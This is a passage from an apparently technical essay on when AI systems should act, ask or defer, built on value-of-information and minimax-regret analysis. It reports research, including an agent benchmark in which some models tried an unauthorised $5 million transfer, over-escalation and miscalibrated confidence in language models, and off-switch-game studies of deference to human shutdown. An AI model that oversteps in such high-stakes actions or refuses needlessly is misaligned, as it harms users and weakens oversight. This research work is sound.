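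The overseer's fallibility matters most when the stakes are high. As $L$ grows, the required agreement approaches $q$ instead of 100%, because the loss from asking becomes negligible and only who is more likely to be right matters. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves this for the case where asking adds no loss. The classifier should then defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's own best guess.

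Their work belongs to a field called learning to defer, in which a system uses examples of an expert's decisions to learn when to hand a case to that expert. The method treats "defer" as one more label that the classifier can output. It can help to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. Suppose the expert is always right about one group of cases and the classifier is too simple to handle both groups. A classifier trained alone to fit both groups may fail at both, whereas joint training lets it specialise in the group that the expert doesn't already cover.

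The formula $q - c/L$ can mislead when different mistakes have different costs. Suppose the user in Case 2 gives the wrong answer one time in 20, whichever hypothesis is true. With $q = 0.95$, the required agreement is 94.9%. The agreement mass is 97%, so by this formula the assistant should delete the archive without asking. But a wrong answer costs 1,000 only if the folder is a permanent record. Otherwise it leaves an unwanted archive in place, which costs 5. The expected loss of asking is therefore

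$$1 + 0.05\,(0.03 \times 1000 + 0.97 \times 5) \approx 2.7$$

Deleting without asking has an expected loss of 30, so the assistant should still ask. The formula fails because it assigns a loss of 1,000 to every mistake the user makes.

*Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) suggests setting the loss from deferring to a fixed amount plus a constant penalty whenever the expert is wrong. This would have the same problem in Case 2. Mozannar and Sontag's general version lets the loss depend on both the true answer and the expert's answer, which the archive requires.

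The assistant might also be able to make the user's answer more reliable, for instance by first showing them a list of who has opened the archive. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) studies systems that choose both an expert and a source of information for that expert, with a penalty for using them. A source may correct one expert's mistake but add little for another. The best choice is the pair with the lowest expected loss, including the penalty, which sometimes means using an expert with no extra information.

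Deferring doesn't always produce an answer. In *Online Learning with Abstentions*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017) study learners that incur a loss when they abstain and then never find out what the right answer was. One of their examples is a voice assistant that says it did not understand, which makes the conversation longer for the user. Such a learner benefits less from abstaining than one that receives the answer and can use it to do better next time.

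### With nobody to ask

If a system can't ask anyone, uncertainty about its objective has surprisingly little effect on how it plans. Suppose each hypothesis $h$ is a reward function $R_h$, which gives a score for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A system that maximises expected reward looks for the policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest total score, averaged over the hypotheses. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, it can average the reward functions first:

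$$\sum_h P(h \mid D)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_h(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \bar{R}(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad \bar{R} = \sum_h P(h \mid D)\,R_h$$

The right-hand side contains only one reward function, $\bar{R}$, so the uncertain system makes the same plans as a system that is certain its objective is $\bar{R}$.

Suppose an action is worth +10 under one hypothesis and −10 under another, and the two are equally probable. Its expected value is 0, the same as for an action worth 0 under both hypotheses. A system that can't ask which hypothesis is true is therefore indifferent about taking either action. Now suppose it can ask, but asking reduces the value of the outcome by 1. Asking about the first action lets the system take it only if it is worth +10, which gives an expected value of 5 before subtracting the 1 for asking. Asking about the second action gains nothing, because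 the answer can't change its value.

The average still reflects how bad an outcome is. If nobody could answer in Case 2, the assistant would leave the archive alone, because refraining has an expected loss of 4.85 and deleting has one of 30. It would do the same if those two losses were certain. But the average doesn't show that the 30 stands for a 3% chance of losing 1,000.

This equivalence holds only if the hypotheses disagree about the reward alone and the system's future observations don't depend on which hypothesis is true. If the hypotheses also disagree about how the world works, as in the PocketOS incident, a single averaged reward function is not enough. If the system may learn more about the objective later, waiting can be better than acting on the current average.

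### Errors in the probabilities

The expected-loss rule needs accurate probabilities. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show that if a system overstates its chance of being right by a constant amount, its effective threshold drops by the same amount. A system that should require 95% agreement but is overconfident by 10 percentage points acts at 85%. That lower threshold would be correct if an error were about 7 times as bad as asking a question, rather than 20 times.

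Shaikh shows that if the system uses the right threshold, its average extra loss is at most $L$ times the average error in its probabilities. If a mistake is as bad as 1,000 questions ($L = 1{,}000$), an average error of one percentage point could add as much loss as ten questions per decision. This is a worst case, because an error in a probability adds loss only when it changes the decision.

The largest losses come from cases where the system is confident and wrong. In a simulation, Shaikh took a share of the problems that the small model would get wrong and gave them the same signals as problems it would get right. As that share rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, yet the small model deferred on fewer problems, 37% instead of 47%.

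In long tasks, an agent's average confidence can hide this problem. Lin and colleagues found that pooling all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

### Implicit thresholds in language models

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured when language models hand over a decision. They had eight models make four kinds of prediction, drawn from records of real decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human.

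Most prompts included a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. The researchers varied this accuracy to estimate the point at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column below converts these thresholds with the formula $1/(1-\tau)$.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
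| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No finite number |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite number |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the hint were always right. Size doesn't explain the differences, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model was much less cautious. Some models' escalation rates moved up and down as accuracy rose, so a single threshold is only a rough summary.

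None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts did not state how bad an error would be. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would go from a model that treats an error as 11 times as bad as an escalation to one that treats it as twice as bad, and the models' documentation might not reveal the change.

The researchers removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. These estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, depending on the model, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with an average estimate of 80% and an actual average of 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments.

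A fifth set of questions concerned which people a self-driving car should save in an accident. The six models tested on it escalated 68% to 100% of the time, and the hint made little difference. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju attribute this to the lack of an objectively correct answer. But every choice also involved deaths, so the stakes were far higher than in the other tasks, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

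### Telling a model what errors cost

In a further test, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. A model should then escalate whenever the stated accuracy is below 75%. They also varied how much the models reasoned before deciding. The table gives the share of decisions that were correct by this standard.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
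| --- | --- | --- |
| No cost stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone helped Qwen much. Reasoning made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but Qwen also escalated less. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because users cannot switch its reasoning off completely. Both models did best with the two changes combined, although the runs with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 for the others.

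Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples in which it read the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made almost no mistakes at cost ratios from 2 to 50, even on the film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

When the researchers removed the hint, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly but invented the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. The invented figure rarely mattered at the most extreme cost ratios, but at a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, only 48% to 68% of the model's decisions were correct.

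Fine-tuning had therefore taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate its own chance of being right. An assistant cleaning a folder would also have to estimate how bad losing a file would be, since users rarely say.

### Actions that change something

AgentAbstain, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, tests agents in a more realistic setting, where they have to notice for themselves that something is wrong. Each of its 263 pairs contains a task the agent should complete and a version in which one change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, means the agent should stop. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random can't score above 25%.

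Of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, almost level with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. GPT-4o scored lowest at 33.0%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and stopped on 59.1% of those they should have stopped on. Only Opus 4.7 was better at stopping than at acting.

About half of the pairs require the agent to change something, for instance by sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest only require it to provide information. The models were no more careful with the first group, even though a mistake there can do lasting damage, which suggests that they probably did not weigh stakes. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of the others. An automated judge classified their responses as refusals at almost the same rate in both groups, 63.0% and 62.0%.

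This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two groups contain different tasks and many changes are easy to undo. But the models also did badly when the stakes were obvious. In the category for high-stakes actions, the best score was 53.3%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 6.7%. Three models tried to transfer \$5 million when they should have stopped, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

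Pochampally's results seem to show the opposite, since every model in that study acted less often when an action was irreversible. The difference may come from how the models learned about the danger. Pochampally's scenarios described the action and asked the model to choose a response, while the agents in AgentAbstain had to stop themselves partway through a task. But in the tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool's output had already revealed it to the agent, so missing the warning was not always the cause.

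Both sets of results will soon be out of date. The newest models in AgentAbstain were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested older and mostly smaller ones. Newer models may not be better at stopping. Between the generations that Liu and colleagues compared, Claude and Gemini models improved at stopping by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at stopping when they should.

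## Value of information

The expected-loss rule treats asking as one more option with a loss of its own. Alternatively, the system can estimate the *value of information*, which is how much better its decision would be, on average, if it learned something first. It should ask only if this value exceeds the burden of asking. Separating the two makes it easier to see when a question would be pointless however easy it is to ask, and when a dangerous action doesn't call for one.

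### What a perfect answer is worth

If an overseer always knows the true hypothesis, a system that asks can take whichever option is best under that hypothesis. A system that doesn't ask has to settle for the option with the lowest expected loss. The difference between the two is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

$$\text{EVPI} = \min_a \sum_h P(h \mid D)\,L(a,h) \;-\; \sum_h P(h \mid D)\,\min_{a'} L(a',h)$$

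Here $a$ and $a'$ range over every option except asking. The second sum doesn't depend on $a$, so it can move inside the minimum:

$$\text{EVPI} = \min_a \sum_h P(h \mid D)\,\Big[L(a,h) - \min_{a'} L(a',h)\Big] = \min_a \mathbb{E}[R(a,h)]$$

The bracket is the regret of $a$ under $h$, so the EVPI equals the expected regret of the best immediate option.

In Case 1 of the shared-folder example, the best immediate option is to rename the files, which has an expected regret of 0.2. The answer is therefore worth 0.2, less than the penalty of 1 for asking, so the assistant should proceed. In Case 2, the best immediate option is to leave the archive alone, which has an expected regret of 4.85. This exceeds the penalty, so the assistant should ask.

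*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to public health. In its example, halving air pollution from transport would prevent an expected 375 strokes a year, with a plausible range of roughly 120 to 800. A decision-maker who requires more than 500 prevented strokes would reject the policy. Learning that the true number is 700 would reverse that decision and gain the equivalent of 200 prevented strokes, the excess over the threshold. Learning that it is 300 would leave the decision unchanged, so the gain would be zero. The EVPI is the average of these gains over many simulated values. A system that can sample hypotheses but can't list them all could estimate its EVPI by averaging the regret of its current choice over the samples.

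### The link with agreement

The EVPI is zero if and only if a single option is optimal under every hypothesis with positive probability. The EVPI equals the lowest expected regret of any option, and regret is never negative, so the EVPI is zero exactly when some option has zero regret under each of those hypotheses. An option has zero regret under a hypothesis exactly when it is optimal under that hypothesis.

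This is almost the condition under which a unanimity rule lets a system act, and the two differ only in how they treat ties. A hypothesis under which the user wouldn't care either way adds nothing to the agreement mass, but it adds nothing to the EVPI either.

Disagreement about the best action is therefore necessary for an answer to have any value. (The decision theorist Brian Hill treats deciding as a burden in itself, which can make deferral worthwhile even when the system learns nothing.) But disagreement isn't enough to justify a question. In Case 1, two of the three hypotheses count against renaming the files, yet the value of the answer is a fifth of the burden of asking. Under a unanimity rule, the system asks whenever the EVPI is above zero, which would make sense if asking imposed no burden.

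Agreement limits the value of an answer only in combination with the stakes. If an action is optimal under hypotheses with a total probability of $p$, and its regret under the others is at most $R_{\max}$, then

$$\text{EVPI} \le (1-p)\,R_{\max}$$

For renaming, this bound is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is the exact value. For deleting the archive, it is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30, far above the true value of 4.85, because the assistant has a safer option than deleting.

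### How a safe fallback caps the value

Suppose the user is in a meeting, and the loss from asking rises from 1 to 6. Under a test that compares only acting with asking, such as Chow's rule, the assistant would ask, because 6 is less than the expected loss of 30 from deleting the archive. But the assistant can also leave the archive alone, at an expected loss of 4.85. An answer can reduce that loss by at most 4.85, which is less than the loss from asking, so the assistant should refrain. The expected-loss rule gives the same result, as long as refraining is one of its options.

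The table shows how the verdict changes with the loss from destroying a record.

| Loss if the archive was a record | Expected loss of deleting | EVPI | Verdict if asking costs 1 | Verdict if asking costs 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Delete | Delete |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | Ask | Delete |
| 1,000 | 30 | 4.85 | Ask | Refrain |
| 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 4.85 | Ask | Refrain |

Once the loss passes about 162, refraining becomes the better immediate option and the EVPI stops rising. Beyond that point, higher stakes strengthen the case against deleting the archive but don't make an answer more valuable.

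Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a version of this result for the off-switch game, in which a robot can act, switch itself off or wait for a human's decision. If the human always decides correctly and waiting is free, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,\Pr(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,\Pr(U<0)\,\big\}$$

where $U$ is the action's worth to the human. One quantity is the good that the robot would forgo by switching itself off, and the other is the harm that it would risk by acting. For the archive they are 4.85 and 30, so $\Delta$ is 4.85. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad, which is the disagreement condition again. If the robot's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve, $\Delta$ grows as the curve widens and shrinks as its centre moves away from zero in either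 direction.

The cap is low only when the fallback is safe. Suppose the disk is almost full, so that keeping the archive causes a loss of 100 whichever hypothesis is true. Deleting is then the best immediate option, with an expected loss of 30. With a perfect answer, the assistant would keep the archive only if it was a record, for an expected loss of 0.03 × 100 = 3. The answer is therefore worth 27, and the assistant should ask even if asking causes a loss of 6. The same would apply to a car in moving traffic, where doing nothing can be as dangerous as any manoeuvre.

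### Which question to ask

Most questions don't reveal the whole truth. The value of a particular question $q$ depends on its possible answers $y$ and on what the system would do after each one:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,h)] - \sum_y P(y)\,\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,h) \mid y]$$

In Case 2, the assistant could ask "Does this folder have to stay intact as a record?" The answer would separate H3 from the other two hypotheses, under which deleting the archive is best, so this question is worth the full 4.85. The assistant could instead ask "Do your colleagues look files up by name?" A "yes" (7% likely) would establish H2 and let the assistant delete the archive, saving 5. A "no" would still leave a chance of just over 3% that the folder is a record, so the assistant would keep the archive. This question is therefore worth only 0.07 × 5 = 0.35.

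A system that tried to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible would choose the question about names, because the answer is harder to predict and carries about 0.37 bits of information, compared with 0.19 for the question about records. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that the more informative of two steps that use equal resources can have an arbitrarily small fraction of the other's value. The proof compares a biased coin whose outcome matters a lot with a fair coin, which always carries more information even though its outcome hardly matters.

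### Answers that may be wrong

The same formula covers unreliable answers. Suppose again that the user in Case 2 is wrong one time in 20, whichever hypothesis is true. If the user says to delete the archive, the probability that the archive is a record falls from 3% to 0.16%, and the assistant should delete it. If the user says to keep it, the probability rises only to 37%, which is still more than enough reason to keep it. The answer is worth about 3.1, down from 4.85.

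The value of asking falls quickly as the user becomes less reliable. Once the user's error rate passes about 11%, the value drops below 1, the loss from asking. Above about 14%, the answer is worth nothing, because even after hearing "delete it", the assistant would expect to lose less by keeping the archive.

The value of an answer can't fall below zero, because a system can always ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to show that information never hurts someone who uses it optimally, and also shows that it can hurt someone who doesn't. In the paper's model, a person may treat an AI system's recommendation as independent evidence when it partly rests on facts the person already knew. This double counting can make the person's decisions worse than they would have been without the recommendation. An assistant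 could make the same mistake with a user's answer, for instance if the user judged the archive from the same file list that the assistant had already read.

A system that defers also loses the protection of being able to ignore the answer it gets. If the user were wrong 20% of the time, following the answer would have an expected loss of about 7, before counting the loss from asking, compared with 4.85 for keeping the archive without asking. Deferring can therefore require a more reliable overseer than asking for advice does. There may still be good reasons to want the assistant to obey, since it may have misjudged how often the user is wrong, but the value of information doesn't account for them.

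An AI system may defer less when its overseer is better informed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a human and an assistant who each see only part of the situation. When both play optimally, giving either of them more information never lowers their expected payoff. Yet in one of the paper's examples, about deleting files, the assistant waits for the human less often when the human knows more. How often a system defers is therefore a poor measure of how well oversight is working.

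### When only several questions would help

Most practical methods assume the system will ask one more question and then act. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, call this the myopic assumption and explain that analysts rely on it because an exact calculation would have to consider every possible sequence of observations.

The shortcut fails when no single answer could change the decision but several together could. In a medical example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If their errors are independent, one positive flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, while two raise it to 83.1%. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, getting both opinions may be very valuable even though either one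 alone is worthless.

The same can happen with the archive. Suppose the assistant can ask two colleagues, each of whom is wrong 15% of the time, independently of the other. One answer is worth nothing, because 15% is above the 14% limit. But if both say to delete the archive, the probability that it is a record falls below 0.1%, and deleting it becomes the better choice. The two answers together are worth about 2.8 and cost 2. An assistant using a one-step calculation would miss this, because it would never ask the first question.

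*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) explains why the weaknesses of calculating only one step ahead are hard to fix. For many objectives, each extra observation helps less than the one before, and picking the best next observation at each step achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. Value of information lacks this guarantee because it may take several observations to justify a change of action. The paper gives efficient exact methods for variables linked in a chain, such as successive readings from one sensor, but proves that the problem is intractable for only slightly more complex structures. An assistant that calculates one step ahead will therefore sometimes ask too few questions, and there is no general way to bound how much it loses.

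### Language models that price their questions

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the one-step calculation into a procedure that a language model can follow during a conversation:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It writes several candidate questions with a fixed set of answers, such as "yes" and "no".
3. For each question, it predicts how a user with each possible intent would answer, and re-estimates the probabilities after each answer.
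4. It calculates how much each question would improve its final choice, on average, and subtracts the cost of asking.
5. It asks the best question if the result is positive. Otherwise it acts.

To test whether the method responds to stakes, the paper uses a two-part version of the game 20 Questions. In one part, the model has to identify an animal from a list of 100, and a correct guess earns 1 point. In the other, it has to diagnose one of 15 diseases, using records of real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis earns 10. Every question carries the same penalty in both parts. The published scores are consistent with a total over ten animal games and one diagnosis, which would let each part contribute up to 10 points.

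The competing methods never asked questions, asked a fixed number, or asked until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. Dong and colleagues tried several settings of these methods and compared their own method with whichever did best at each cost. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Cost per question | Best competing method | Its score | Score using value of information | Difference |
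| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 90% confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 90% confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 50% confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The best confidence threshold fell from 90% to 50% as the penalty for asking a question rose, as expected from the formula $1 - c/L$. A developer using the 90% threshold would have had to notice the change and retune. The value-of-information method adjusted without tuning and performed best at the three lowest penalties.

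The two losses, especially the one at 0.20, suggest that Gemini overestimated what its questions would achieve, though they could be bad luck. A system with accurate estimates asks only when it expects to gain more than the question costs, so on average it should never do worse than a system that doesn't ask. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals, and errors on diseases matter most because a correct diagnosis earns ten times as much. Overestimating the value of questions wastes little when the cost per question is low, but the waste becomes substantial at 0.20 each.

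The exact scores are also uncertain. A separate table for the same model gives the method a score of 7.38 at a cost of 0.01, not 8.64, although the method leads in both. With GPT-4.1 at that cost, the method scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. Allowing 20 questions per game scored 14.40, so asking as much as possible is hard to beat when the cost per question is this low.

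The question counts show the effect of stakes more directly. When the cost rose from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini's questions about animals fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per game, while its questions about diseases fell only from 7.6 to 7.0. GPT-4.1's counts barely changed in either part. In one medical case that Dong and colleagues describe, the model reached 90% confidence in a wrong diagnosis after nine questions. A 90% threshold would have ended the questioning there, but the value-of-information method continued and reached the correct diagnosis after the thirteenth question.

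### When the user can correct the result

An assistant can also learn what a user wants by acting, if the user will object to a mistake and the assistant can then fix it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) accounts for this with a method called REVOIR, which compares the value of asking and then acting with the value of acting and then, if necessary, receiving a correction.

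In tests of REVOIR, a language model played the user and asked ambiguous questions, such as ones whose answer depends on an unstated date or place. When the assistant's answer ended the conversation, REVOIR answered about as well as two methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty. With GPT-5.4-mini, those methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. When the user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR was the only one of the methods tested that reduced the combined number of questions and corrections on Llama-3.1-8B. The others kept asking questions and still received corrections.

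In a second test, an agent planned cooking tasks for a user with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically for the task, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. REVOIR also beat a policy of always asking by about six percentage points.

More reasoning did not make the calculation unnecessary. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, it asked very few questions at reasoning effort settings above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model spent the extra effort on composing a better answer rather than on checking whether it had understood the request. On the smallest model, however, a simpler method that generated 20 candidate responses and took a majority vote on whether to ask slightly outscored REVOIR, though it used much more computation.

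For the shared folder, the possibility of correction favours acting in Case 1, since the user can complain about the new file names and the assistant can restore the old ones. It doesn't help in Case 2, where the user would complain only after the assistant had deleted the only copy. If deleted files went to a recoverable trash folder, the loss from a mistake might be 10 instead of 1,000. The user's answer would then be worth only 0.3, and the assistant could delete the archive without asking.

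REVOIR looks only one step ahead, which its developers acknowledge as a limitation, and they have not yet tested it with real users. Real users may be less willing than simulated ones to keep correcting an assistant that could have asked them first.

### A robot that has failed

In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (September 2026), Pathak and Krishna calculated when a robot should ask for help after failing a task, then checked whether AI models ask at those times. A robot that drops an object, for example, might need to grip harder, or it might need to lift differently because the object is heavy. It can act on its own diagnosis or first ask a person what went wrong.

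The right repair costs 1, and a wrong one adds 10. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a vague reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After a vague reply, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis, which is correct with probability $p$. If a question costs $c$, the robot should ask when

$$p < \frac{8 - c}{8.5}$$

| Cost of a question | Ask if the robot's diagnoses are right less often than |
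| --- | --- |
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 10 | Never ask |

If asking a question adds a loss of 3, a robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because it expects to lose 5.4 by asking and 7.0 by acting. A robot that is right 80% of the time should act, because it expects to lose 3.0 by acting and 4.8 by asking. If asking adds a loss of 8 or more, even a robot that is always wrong should not ask, because the person's help reduces its loss by only 8 on average. A robot that is right more than about 94% of the time should not ask even if asking adds no loss, because it follows whatever cause the person names, including in the 5% of answers that are wrong.

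Pathak and Krishna tested six open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters on simulated failures. From camera images alone, none diagnosed failed grasps more accurately than always guessing the most common cause, which was right 40% of the time. A model with an accuracy of about 32% should ask when a question costs 1 or 3 and act when it costs 6 or 10, but none of the six followed this pattern. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked every time at every cost, while Llama 3.2 asked only 19% to 29% of the time, even at the low costs. Cosmos-Reason2 asked 11% of the time under one wording of the prompt and 89% under another.

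Stated confidence couldn't have guided them either. On the failed grasps, Qwen2.5-VL reported a confidence of 50 every time and Cosmos-Reason2 reported 100, even when it answered that it couldn't determine the cause. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend deciding whether to ask based on a model's measured accuracy and on stated costs. The tests used only 35 or 36 episodes per failure type, and larger models may do better, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

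The robot's force sensors were another source of information besides a person. A simple classifier identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time from the force data, compared with about 55% from the robot's camera. When Pathak and Krishna gave the models a short text summary of the force data, four of the six beat the 40% baseline. If the penalty is 0.5 for reading the sensors and 6 or more for asking a person, reading the sensors is the best choice for four of the models.

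When the models did ask, their accuracy rose to between 70% and 81%, close to the simulated person's 80%. But that person had described each cause in the same words as the list of options. When the replies sounded like ordinary speech, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 77% to 48% for Cosmos3-Nano, but hardly changed for the other two models. By the formula above, a robot that misunderstands that many answers should ask much less often than one that understands them.

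## Minimax regret and tail-risk rules

The expected-loss rule weights each hypothesis by its posterior probability, but a system that assigns a 3% chance to disaster may be wrong about the 3%. A designer might therefore want to weight the worst hypotheses more heavily than the rule does.

Minimax regret gives the worst hypothesis all the weight, however improbable it is. Conditional value at risk gives the worst hypotheses extra weight, up to a limit, while value at risk gives the very worst ones no weight.

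### Minimising the greatest regret

Minimax regret comes from statistics, where Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, presented it as a rule for people who don't want to put probabilities on the hypotheses. It has three steps:

1. Calculate the regret of every option under each hypothesis.
2. For each option, note its greatest regret under any hypothesis.
3. Choose the option whose greatest regret is smallest.

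In symbols, the system chooses the option $a$ that minimises $\max_h R(a,h)$. In the shared-folder example, the greatest regrets are as follows.

| | Case 1: renaming files | Case 2: deleting an archive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed | 2 | 1000 |
| Refrain | 5 | 5 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 |
| Verdict | Ask | Ask |

Asking a reliable overseer always has a regret of $c$, so the system acts alone only if some option has a regret of at most $c$ under every hypothesis. This is a unanimity rule that ignores disagreements when the regret at stake is less than $c$. If a bad file name caused a loss of 0.8 instead of 2, the assistant would rename the files without asking, whereas under strict unanimity it would still ask.

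Savage also allows random choices. If asking about the file names carried a loss of 1.5 instead of 1, the assistant could do better by renaming them with probability 5/7 and otherwise leaving them alone. Its expected regret would then be about 1.43 under every hypothesis. The other comparisons in this section don't include random choices.

### Regret compared with loss

An older rule, maximin, uses losses instead of regrets and selects the option whose greatest loss is smallest. (It is called maximin because, stated in terms of payoffs, it maximises the minimum payoff.) In both shared-folder cases it selects the same options as minimax regret, because under every hypothesis some option loses nothing.

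The two rules give different answers when some losses are unavoidable. Suppose again that the disk is almost full, so keeping the archive causes a loss of 100 whichever hypothesis is true.

| | Loss under H1 or H2 | Loss under H3 | Greatest loss | Greatest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete | 0 | 1000 | 1000 | 900 |
| Keep | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ask | 1 | 101 | 101 | 1 |

Under maximin, the assistant keeps the archive without asking, although there is a 97% chance that the answer would save 99. If the archive is a record, the assistant has to keep it and lose 100 anyway, so asking only makes the worst case worse. Under minimax regret, the unavoidable 100 doesn't count, so the assistant asks.

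Savage used a similar example to argue that maximin is untenable. A person suspects that a ladder is defective and can either use it or throw it away and buy another. Someone who follows maximin will throw the ladder away no matter how many tests suggest that it is sound, because no test can improve the outcome if the ladder is defective. A deferral rule that makes information worthless in this way can hardly work.

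### Which hypotheses are on the list

Minimax regret uses the list of hypotheses but not their probabilities. If H3 had a probability of one in a billion, the expected loss from deleting the archive would be one millionth, yet the assistant would still accept a loss of 1 to ask first. If the designer removed H3 from the list, the assistant would delete the archive without asking.

Savage gives the example of being offered an even-money bet that American cars will have stopped using internal combustion engines by 1970. The minimax regret rule recommends tossing a fair coin to decide whether to accept, although almost anyone in 1954, when his book first appeared, would have been confident that the engines would still be in use.

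The rule can also give up a lot in likely cases for a tiny gain in the worst one. When a statistician estimates a proportion from a large sample, the minimax estimate can have a slightly smaller maximum error than the sample proportion. In Savage's example, the minimax estimate is at most 0.64% better, and only when the true proportion is close to one half. If the true proportion is 60%, the sample proportion is 3.5% better.

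Savage also applied the rule to groups whose members share the same values but disagree about the facts. The group picks the option that minimises the largest regret any member expects. Savage called this flagrantly undemocratic, because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or a hundred do. In practice, whoever applies the rule must first exclude opinions that seem absurd. The designer of an AI system must likewise exclude some hypotheses, because for almost any action somebody could invent one under which it is a disaster. Choosing which hypotheses to keep then brings probability back into the rule, for instance if the designer drops those below some probability cutoff.

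Savage thought the rule could still be reasonable when the smallest achievable regret is low compared with what the alternatives risk, which easily obtained observations often make possible. Case 2 fits that description because asking guarantees a regret of 1, while deleting the archive risks a regret of 1,000. But by 1971 Savage had lost faith in the approach, and the preface to the second edition lists minimax rules among "ill-founded" statistical methods.

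### Which options are on the menu

Regret also depends on the system's other options. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, illustrate this with a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. The fall broke either one cupcake or ten, and the client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or open the container and check. Adding an option with twice the gains and losses of continuing changes the choice.

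| | Payoff if one is broken | Payoff if ten are broken | Greatest regret | Greatest regret with the bolder option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
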